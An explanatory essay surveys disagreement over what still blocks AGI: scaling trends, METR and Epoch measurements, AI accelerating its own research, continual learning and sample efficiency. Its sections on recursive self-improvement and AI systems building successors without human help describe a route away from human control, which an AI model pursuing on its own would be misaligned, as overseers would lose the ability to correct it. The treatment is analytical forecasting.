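# Expert disagreement about the hardest remaining obstacles to advanced AI, and how far to trust expert intuition

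## What is the disagreement about?

Advanced AI, which most of the field calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Researchers disagree about which obstacles remain, meaning capabilities or understanding that present systems lack and AGI seems to require. Some say the main obstacle is learning from experience. Others say it is an internal model of how the world works, abstraction, reliability, or original thought. Still others think only engineering is left. Much of what they all offer is intuition, or judgement that they cannot fully explain, and people with decades in the field firmly hold opposite intuitions.

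An argument from February 2023 contains most elements of the wider dispute. It began with *AGI in sight* (2023), a post by staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They wrote that they could think of no obstacle likely to last more than six months once somebody worked on it. Five years earlier they had seen many obstacles, but since then researchers had built capable game-playing agents, good image and speech models, and better robots. They gave AGI a "significant probability" of arriving in under five years, which means before February 2028. They also told readers to treat them as biased, since they worked at Conjecture. They said anyone with a technical understanding of AI could reply that major obstacles remained, as long as the reply did not name those obstacles.

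One commenter under *AGI in sight* defended that condition on the ground that people who are wrong about an obstacle have no reason to talk, while those who are right would speed up something dangerous by talking. Another thought it created an "unhealthy epistemic environment". The second commenter has the better case on the narrow question of evidence, because nobody can check afterwards whether unnamed obstacles were overcome on schedule.

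A commenter on *AGI in sight* did not want readers to think the six-month claim was a common view in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data). The commenter offered to bet that ten authors from the field's main conferences would name more than ten well-defined obstacles, "not entirely overlapping". Someone replied that this was the wrong group to ask, because most machine-learning researchers see too narrow a slice of the field to realise how close AGI is, and people "in the trenches" almost always think the work is going slower than it is. But they agreed that the ten authors would "all be right about what bottlenecks there are" and wrong only about the speed.

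Another commenter, who was not a computer scientist, supported the reply with two anecdotes. Google had seemed to panic when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, although Google had very competent engineers working on the same problem. And some language researchers the commenter had just met felt that problems they had considered unsolvable in the near future had been solved overnight. These anecdotes are some evidence that specialists misjudge timing, and past lists of obstacles did shrink. But they are not much evidence that people with a broader view judge timing well, since someone who has never worked on a bottleneck may underrate it for that reason.

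### How a language model learns

Most of the dispute is about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run the network over an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and compare its prediction at each position with the token that came next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. If the model gave it 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this many times. The network learns whatever helps it predict,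 including rules of grammar and facts about France, without anyone programming them in.

A pretrained model only continues text, so developers use reinforcement learning to make it more useful. The model attempts a task and is rewarded for a good attempt, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings of answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (October 2025), Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out that the method works best where good performance is indisputable, as in mathematics and coding. But in ordinary jobs, colleagues give conflicting feedback, and a piece of work may have several right versions or none that anyone can verify.

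Hastings-Woodhouse divides the inputs to AI into data, algorithms (the instructions for learning from the data) and computing power, or compute. Scaling means increasing the compute, the data and the amount of training without changing the basic method. By one estimate that Hastings-Woodhouse reports, scaling can go much further. The research group Epoch estimated that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4. That is roughly the increase from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4.

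This is why so many arguments about obstacles turn into arguments about scaling. If scaling removes an obstacle, nobody has to understand it first, but if the obstacle requires a new algorithm, more chips help indirectly, by letting researchers try more ideas. The two cases are hard to separate, though. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study which found that the biggest past algorithmic advances needed large increases in hardware to develop and validate.

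### What "hardest" can mean

A researcher who calls an obstacle the hardest may mean only that it will take the longest, because a great deal of work remains even though everyone knows roughly what to do next. A commenter in the 2023 thread saw self-driving cars this way, noting that several companies had a clear idea of what they were building and spent billions over a decade, but still made little progress compared with expectations.

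Or the researcher may mean that nobody knows how to begin. One participant in the discussion under *AGI in sight*, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, believed that at least one obstacle remained before dangerous superhuman AI. This person had seen no good work towards solving it and saw no way to solve it in the short term, yet thought the next generation of models might get past it "without even trying". Not knowing where to start reflects present understanding and is weak evidence of when the problem will be solved.

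Another claim is that present methods will never remove the obstacle, however far anyone scales them. A commenter who put AGI about 20 years away argued that current models are impressive to some extent but work very differently from how AGI will work. This claim is about methods, so someone who holds it could still expect AGI fairly soon if they also thought a better method was close.

*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* describes how different the first two feel, based on the writer's own experience of solving problems. Some problems end in an "aha" moment, when a clever reframing makes a confusing problem straightforward. The writer grinds away at others until nothing remains to do, and finds these disconcerting because, without a moment of victory, it is hard to be sure that the difficulty has gone. The piece leaves open which of these ways will lead to AGI.

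The meanings also imply different patterns of progress, so two researchers who both say "reliability is the hardest part" may expect quite different results. It helps to ask which meaning they intend. If an obstacle will merely take a long time to overcome, performance should improve slowly and steadily. If nobody knows how to begin, there should be little progress and then perhaps a jump. If present methods cannot remove it, larger models should stall on that ability while they improve at others.

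### Whether it exists, whether it matters, how long it takes

In the exchange about the bet, the commenter claimed that researchers could name more than ten obstacles. The person who replied accepted the obstacles but disputed how long they would take to overcome. Conjecture's staff could have accepted them too, since there could be ten obstacles even if each were overcome within six months. If anyone had run the bet, it would have shown what ten authors believed, but not whether they were right.

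The disagreement involves at least three judgements: whether present systems lack a given ability, whether AGI requires it, and how long developing that ability will take. People can agree on any one of these and disagree on another.

Robotics is a clear example of disagreement over whether an obstacle must be overcome to reach advanced AI. Conjecture's staff had listed robots among their signs of progress. A commenter objected that robotics was moving much more slowly than the rest of machine learning, and that AI was nowhere near as close to human motor control as to human writing. Conjecture's staff agreed that progress had been slower. A second commenter asked why this should not make people more sceptical about AGI in general. They argued that robots must be reliable because mistakes destroy hardware, that even language models and image generators were not reliable enough to trust without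 supervision, and that something fundamental might still be missing. The first commenter accepted that the lack of capable robots was some evidence against AGI arriving soon, but called it "somewhat of a red herring" because the danger they had in mind came from reasoning and planning.

The two commenters agreed about the state of robotics but disagreed about what it implied. The second thought robots were clumsy because they lacked something that reasoning would need too, which puts reliability near the top of the list of obstacles. The first put robotics near the bottom, because a system could reason and plan dangerously well without ever folding a shirt. The crux (a question whose answer would change a party's mind about the larger dispute) is whether robots fail for a reason that also limits purely mental work, and more footage of robots dropping things would not settle that.

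Whether robotics is necessary also depends on the definition of AGI, and several commenters complained that the post never gave one. A system with no body could qualify under the definition at the head of this section, which covers nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI's definition, as Hastings-Woodhouse quotes it, is a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A lot of economically valuable work is physical, so a reader who takes that wording literally has a much stronger reason to count robotics as an obstacle.

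The 2023 commenters disagreed widely about how long AGI would take, even when they agreed that obstacles remained. One commenter on *AGI in sight* put the research hurdles at "only about three years' worth". Another gave a median of eight or nine years to AGI, and others said about ten or about twenty. One said they did not know, because a vast effort might solve the large remaining obstacles as early as the following week, but a naive faith in clever researchers would have predicted solutions by 2020.

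Some of this spread comes from differing assumptions, rarely stated, about whether the obstacles can be solved in parallel or only one after another. Suppose ten remain and each needs six months of work. Ten teams working in parallel would finish in six months, but if each solution depends on the previous one, the work would take five years. The commenter who estimated about ten years made the related point that bottleneck problems often need serial time, which money cannot easily buy.

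### Where the estimates come from

Forecasters use the term "inside view" for an estimate based on a causal picture of what has to happen in the particular case. One commenter on *AGI in sight* took this approach, sketching a program that would design new AI architectures, test each on a broad set of tasks and use the scores to design better ones. The commenter went through the parts and found no obstacle except the need for a lot of human labour and compute.

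Taking the outside view means judging by how similar cases turned out, leaving aside the causal story. The commenter with the eight-or-nine-year median used it against the six-month claim, listing how long well-funded labs had taken to finish projects narrower than AGI. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, took at least a year and a half to reach professional strength. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took at least three years to reach its published form, and OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 took at least two and a half.

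This is a good argument, but the outside view can support either side. Conjecture's staff were also using it when they recalled how many obstacles had been overcome in five years. The record of obstacles that experts once named gives reason for confidence that the next ones will be overcome, while the record of individual research projects makes six months look far too short. Both records can be accurate, so choosing between them requires an inside view of which cases are really similar.

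A person's independent impression, which rests on their own reasoning alone, can differ from their all-things-considered belief, which also gives weight to what other people think. The participant who had been in AI since 1979 separated the two unusually well. This person saw an unsolved obstacle and no way through it, but counted that impression as "pretty weak evidence", because models kept showing surprising abilities and many people in the field were younger, smarter and more creative. All things considered, the participant believed that Conjecture's staff were mostly right about short timelines.

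If surveyors had asked this person only for a date, they would have recorded one more forecast that AGI is coming soon and nothing about the obstacle. They might also have counted other people's optimism twice, once in those people's own answers and again in this one. The same can happen with a sceptic who defers to sceptical colleagues. This double counting matters more because colleagues hear much of each other's reasoning and opinion divides partly by employer, with many people inside the AI companies expecting AGI sooner than broader groups of experts do.

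## Why do some researchers see no fundamental obstacle left?

Conjecture's staff based their 2023 claim mostly on how quickly earlier obstacles had fallen. People who hold a similar view in 2026 can cite more evidence, and some of them run the companies that build the models. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in January that, judging by current improvements, AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", as Semafor reported. His claim was stronger by September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without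 human help. He would have little reason to propose such limits if he thought a missing principle stood in the way.

OpenAI's leaders want to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", and the company says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit when investors believe such claims, although Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, used his to argue for slowing down.

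Broadly, these researchers argue that capability has risen steadily as developers put in more compute, data and research, so it will probably keep rising. They add that abilities critics thought would need a new principle arrived without one. And if some idea is still missing, they expect AI systems that do AI research to find it sooner than people would. This last claim matters most because it would apply even to an obstacle that nobody has identified.

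### More inputs, more capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models that were tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, then fits these numbers so that the model's expected score is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score about half. The highest ECI in Epoch's tables rose from about 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 150 (GPT-5, August 2025), and *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) puts OpenAI's newest flagship at 167.

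Growth in training compute and better algorithms seem to account for most of this progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used Epoch's data to estimate that the index rises by about 15 points with each tenfold increase in training compute (6.5 points per unit of natural log). The relationship has stayed close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add nine or ten points. One estimate is that better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, which would add about seven more. The total is a little above the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch has observed since 2024. This is only a rough check, since the compute figures for recent models are uncertain.

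But the line is straight only on a logarithmic axis, so each further 15 points takes ten times as much compute as the last 15, unless better algorithms reduce the amount needed.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, uses a more concrete measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 3.5 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives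 a doubling time of roughly four months.

This measure has almost stopped working. In May METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above that are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that are shorter than that and many that are longer, and it has too few long ones. So the time horizon cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down after the spring of 2026, the period Amodei's claim is about. A 50% success rate is also low for most jobs, and horizons are much shorter when the required rate is higher.

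Both measures also depend mostly on tasks with checkable results. They are good evidence that more inputs bring more of the abilities developers can test, and weaker evidence about everything else.

### Gaps that closed without a new theory

Researchers who hold this view most often cite programming. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Developers achieved this with larger networks, more and better data, and reinforcement learning on problems with automatic checks, without first having to work out what programming consists of. Reinforcement learning is decades old, which weakens any objection that it counts as a new principle.

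Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 essay in which Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, claims that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". He means improvements such as better filtering of pretraining text and better material for later training. If he is right, developers can close a gap in ability by building the right data, which is laborious but needs no breakthrough. The claim also supports the opposing view, because it suggests that developers have been adding abilities one at a time while the underlying learning method has changed little. The next ability would then need its own data too.

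In September, the podcaster Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked Millidge and two other researchers to suppose that superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036, and to give the most likely technical reason. Millidge answered that models might become extremely good at whatever people turn into a benchmark or a training environment, while a persistent gap between those environments and the real world blocked progress on everything else. He thought it would be worse if continual learning also stayed unsolved. But he called this scenario unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.

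John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed but emphasized a cycle in which people greet each new model as AGI, use it for a month or so, and begin to find it dumb. Each model catches up with people in some areas but is then limited by its weakest ones, such as judgement or checking its own work. There may be more of these cycles than anyone expects.

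For Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, the question was how far the current recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. (The recipe is the transformer, the standard network design for language models, plus reinforcement learning.)

Developers could overcome the obstacle Schulman describes with more rounds of what they already do, without any new idea, so it delays AGI but doesn't make it harder to understand. The obstacle Millidge describes would be a failure to generalise that more environments might never fix. O'Neill doubts the method itself, which comes closest of the three to the view that researchers must still discover something fundamental.

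### Letting AI find what is missing

Even if O'Neill's doubt proved right, optimists could answer that AI can search for the better learning algorithm itself. In the scenario described in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI first becomes good enough at coding and AI research to automate its own development. Within months, it produces the data and training environments for its successors and develops a learning algorithm with human sample efficiency, meaning that it needs no more experience than a person to acquire a skill. It can then learn other kinds of work from very little human data. Optimists expect the first stage to be the easiest because code is simple to check and AI companies already employ experts in coding and AI research.

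The step from checkable improvements to a new learning algorithm is doubtful. Researchers can confirm in an afternoon that a program makes training 3% faster, but an idea that might let machines learn from as few examples as humans do could look useless for years. According to Transformer's article, solving that problem will probably take new paradigms.

There is good evidence that AI now does much of the work of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and leading a piece of work is not the same as having the idea behind it. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison closer to research taste, the skill of judging which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone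 tests them. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on research decisions, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to around $600 in late August. This spending shows that researchers use the agents heavily, but it doesn't measure what the agents contribute.

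The evidence on whether all this has made the models improve faster changed during the autumn. In September Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of progress. On 5 November METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside the company. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

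Part of the change came from better data, because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone looking only at the public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The result surprised several people who follow the subject closely, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

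Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) details the serious limits that METR listed. The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any comparison with it look better. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In his reply, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also repeated METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

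According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, some sceptics answered that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing even faster than its capabilities. METR's finding about training compute does not fully answer this objection, because experiments and AI assistants need chips too. Outsiders cannot settle the question because so much evidence is missing from the published report.

AI very probably speeds up AI research, perhaps by a lot, but this evidence doesn't show it finding the kind of idea needed to answer O'Neill's doubt. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's AI agents to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest goes quickly at first and then slows down. METR tried something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as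 possible. Over 82 steps, contributors had made training 33 times faster, and each further 1% took roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, AI agents have made only small contributions to the task so far.

### Experiments, chips and real-world data

In 2025 Ege Erdil, then at Epoch, made the best-known case against a rapid takeover of research by AI. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, with a 30% chance within ten. He argued that real research is as messy as other office work and so no easier to automate. He also thought AI research needs experiments and data as well as thought. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, each researcher could run only a thousandth as many experiments. Like the study that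 Hastings-Woodhouse cites, he linked the best software improvements to growing compute, and he added that many seem to work only at large scale.

The compute figures give this some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. But two researchers who tried to measure how far extra labour can substitute for experimental compute got inconclusive results. Erdil called his own arguments on this point "not very strong", and he gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for several months with little growth in compute.

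His 20 years came from a different calculation. He expected AI workers, at first, to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replace. If present price trends continue, in 20 years spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. He also extrapolated the chip maker Nvidia's revenue and found that it would match the world's wages for remote work in seven or eight years, but he lengthened that estimate because he expected growth to slow. Growth has not slowed so far. Fortune (August 2026), in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, reported growth of 106% in a year. This counts against the slowdown he expected, though one strong year does not refute a forecast that runs for decades.

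Cunningham and colleagues turned the dispute about feedback into something measurable. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given capability takes half as much compute to reach, and let *C* be AI capability. Researchers improve *A*, a higher *A* raises *C*, and a higher *C* helps researchers improve *A* again. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress would keep speeding up, even with no more people or chips, if

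(effect of *A* on new improvements) + (effect of *C* on new improvements) × (effect of *A* on *C*) > 1.

The first term measures how past progress makes further progress easier or harder. In most industries it is well below 1 because people find the easy ideas first. The AI loop therefore has to make up the difference.

The paper rearranges the condition into a product of three quantities, which must exceed 1. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability is the 6.5 from the ECI line. The third quantity, the extra research productivity from one more ECI point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. There is little evidence for its value. Engineers at Anthropic said that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025,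 when the paper assumes the benefit was about zero. That is about 9% a point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. At the required 15%, the same 16 points would have made them about nine times as productive.

On these figures the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, and the fourfold claim is very probably too high, according to the paper. Also in September, Naam judged in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain an acceleration. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful for research, so the latest value may well be higher. In October, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their own gain at about twelvefold. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls and because speeding up individuals does not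 necessarily speed up the company by as much.

All of this is consistent with METR's finding that progress had nearly doubled, because AI can make research go twice as fast without starting a process that keeps accelerating by itself.

The same paper shows how an acceleration could fade. Suppose training has two stages that each need 50 units of resources, and AI cuts one to a hundredth of that. The total falls from 100 to 50.5, so efficiency less than doubles, and almost all of the remainder goes to the stage that AI cannot improve. Schulman described much the same effect when he said that models which write far more code than a person do not make him a hundred times more productive.

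Optimists reasonably reply to the compute argument that the important discoveries may have worked only at large scale because laboratories that were adding chips every year had no reason to look for any other kind. AI that chooses better experiments would also get more out of the same chips. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. In November METR saw no sign that anything would greatly slow progress over the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and had no confidence in that conclusion.

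Erdil disputes the speed of progress, but he does not say that a principle is missing. He thinks compute and data have to grow alongside research effort, and he considers explosive economic growth plausible once they have. Chips, data and money are all still growing, so present methods could reach AGI even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining. His argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a transformation within months, but a weak reason to believe in a fundamental obstacle.

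### What would count against this view

The clearest bad sign would be if developers kept multiplying training compute but the ECI stopped rising, since that would mean more scaling no longer improved capability much. A slowdown caused only by a shortage of money or electricity would mean something different, because the methods might still work if developers had the resources to keep scaling.

Another would be a widening split between tasks with an automatic check and tasks without one. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow abilities, such as optimising code, and may not spread. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This fits the worry that gains won't spread, but it is weak evidence for now because firms are slow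 to adopt new tools. It would be much stronger if executives still gave the same answers after several more years of benchmark gains in widely used models.

The claim about AI research is harder to test from outside. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* models the feedback loop and finds that it can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. So neither a fast year nor an ordinary one proves much. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic's pace fell back to its rate before October 2025 while Claude led more of the research and compute kept growing. That would suggest AI had solved the easier problems and could not solve the rest. But Amodei now wants companies to slow down on purpose, and if they do, outsiders will need to know what the laboratories chose not to try before they can interpret a slow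 year.

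## Why do others think learning from experience is the hardest part?

A second group of researchers has doubts similar to O'Neill's about the current approach. They think the main obstacle is continual learning, which is a system's ability to retain what it learns from new experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. A person hired as an editor is usually much better at the job after six months. A language model can pick up an employer's preferences during one session, but it starts the next session without them.

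Members of this group disagree about the cause, and some expect AGI within five or ten years. When they call learning from experience the hardest part, they mostly mean that nobody yet knows how to do it well. Few claim it will take many decades.

### Why a deployed model stops learning

A model's knowledge is in its parameters, or weights. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026, developers freeze the weights of their leading models before releasing them. Whatever a user then teaches the model exists only in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. The model uses that text to predict each new token, so it can follow a correction for the rest of the session. After that, the text is gone and the weights are unchanged. Products that seem to remember a user keep notes in a separate database and copy them back into the context.

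Patel (2025) described writing an essay with a language model. The model's first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and told it what was wrong. By about the fifth paragraph its suggestions were good, but by the end of the session it had lost what it had learned about his style.

The obvious remedy is to update the weights after each session, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, can show how this happens. Suppose its output for the inputs *x* and *y* is *ax* + *by*, and it has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1, using *a* = *b* = 1. It is then trained to output 3 when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Training changes each weight according to its effect on the error, and *b* has no effect here because *y* is zero. So *a* rises to 3, *b* stays at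 1, and the network now outputs 4 when both inputs are 1. The weights *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would have given the correct output for both examples, and training that alternated between the two would have found them.

The toy network had room for both lessons but still lost the first. Large models have billions of weights, which many skills share, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. Developers therefore mix old material in with the new, which protects old skills but makes every update bigger and slower. They also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. LoRA works for modest adjustments but does poorly with large new skills.

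Brains seem to avoid the problem by dividing the work. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Current language models have a rough equivalent of the neocortex but not of the hippocampus.

Another reason for developers to freeze the weights is that users could otherwise teach a model to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also pointed out that a model which keeps learning after release may no longer be the model that passed the safety tests. A company might therefore hold back a working method for continual learning, so the absence of such methods from commercial products is weaker evidence than it seems that developers don't have one.

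### How much experience a learner needs

The complaint is about low sample efficiency as well as forgetting, since a model that never forgot anything would still be a poor employee if it needed ten thousand examples to learn each lesson.

The best-known comparison is between human drivers and self-driving cars. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares its writer with the robotaxi company Waymo. As a teenager, the writer completed the 50 hours of supervised driving that Florida required, and has since driven for 14 years without an accident. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the system has had over 130,000 times as much road experience as the writer had after those supervised hours.

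That ratio exaggerates the difference. It includes the miles Waymo's cars drove after they were good enough to carry passengers, and a teenager has had years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), accepted much of this in Patel's November 2025 interview with him, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that at five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive. Evolution may have supplied most of what people need for vision and movement.

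Sutskever instead bases his argument on mathematics and programming. Both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, yet people learn them from little data and make fewer strange mistakes than models do. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning. This is a good answer to the view that inheritance explains the whole human advantage. But mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as judging space and quantity, so inheritance could still explain part of it. Sutskever also conceded that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the human method harder to copy.

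Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel in 2025, considered what would happen if this gap closed. He estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, about 3,000 times as many. He argued that if an algorithm could learn as efficiently as the best people, using as much computation as a brain does, existing chips could produce something vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt took this as a reason to expect that AI will fully automate AI research before it matches the best human learners.

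### What each of them thinks is missing

Sutskever thinks the fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a model that, when asked to fix a bug, introduces a second one, then brings back the first when he points out the second. Yet the same model does very well on hard tests. He explained the mismatch by imagining two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first, partly because developers choose reinforcement-learning tasks with the published tests in mind.

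If Sutskever is right, training a model on more tasks will give it more practice without fixing the underlying weakness. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do. He also believes that some principle of machine learning would fix the problem, but he declined to say what he thinks it is because companies no longer share such ideas freely. Conjecture's staff had asked sceptics not to name the obstacles. Sutskever names the obstacle but withholds his solution, so outsiders can check his view only slightly better than that of a sceptic who complied with Conjecture's request.

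Sutskever pictures the goal differently from the definition of AGI used so far. No person could do nearly all cognitive work at any given time, because each person lacks most of the necessary knowledge. He therefore imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

Sutskever has not said publicly whether SSI has built such a learner. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported claims that the company's first model updates its weights while it reads a document. One investor said a launch was days away, but Sutskever did not comment. In October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* put the company's total reported funding at $8 billion. Investors take his intuition seriously, but neither their funding nor the claims about the model are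 evidence about the method.

Richard Sutton, who helped to found the study of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, put more weight on what a system learns from. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that learning from records of human behaviour limits a system to roughly what people already know. They want agents that act over long periods and learn from the consequences, with rewards that come from the world instead of from people's opinions of an answer. Sutton's view is awkward for believers in scaling because he also wrote "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods using lots of computation usually beat attempts to copy human thinking.

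An idea that Sutton developed with Andrew Barto in the 1980s shows how learning from consequences can work. It is called temporal-difference learning, and neuroscientists later found the same algorithm at work in the brain's dopamine system. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of how well things will turn out from each situation. After every step it corrects the estimate for the situation it has just left:

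new *V*(before) = old *V*(before) + *α* × [reward + *V*(after) − old *V*(before)]

The number *α* sets how big each correction is. Suppose a chess player puts the chance of winning at 60%, loses a piece, and now puts it at 30%. The bracket is −0.3, so the player can learn from the blunder immediately. By contrast, in the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, which Sutskever described to Patel, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, and that one grade is then applied to every step. Sutskever expects value functions, which are estimates like *V*, to make training more efficient. But he thinks developers could get the same results without them, only more slowly, so he doesn't consider them the missing principle.

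Sutton and Silver's proposal has worked best in games, where a program can play itself millions of times and the winner is always clear. Office work produces far fewer outcomes, and many are slow or ambiguous. An agent learning from its own experience there would also need much better sample efficiency, which brings their view close to Sutskever's.

At Google, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads work on the Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if somebody had shown them to him seven years earlier. As The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reported, he still thinks they lack the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said at the company's I/O conference that AGI was possible within five years. The two statements fit together if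 the missing ability is a research problem of ordinary size. (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also complains that language models learn badly, but he blames the lack of a world model.)

Patel, who is not a researcher, argues from his own experience of using models. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the models five out of ten. He still hired people because they noticed small things and improved. He argued that instructions don't replace practice. Nobody would learn the saxophone, he said, from a teacher who sent each pupil away at the first mistake and gave the next one written notes on what went wrong.

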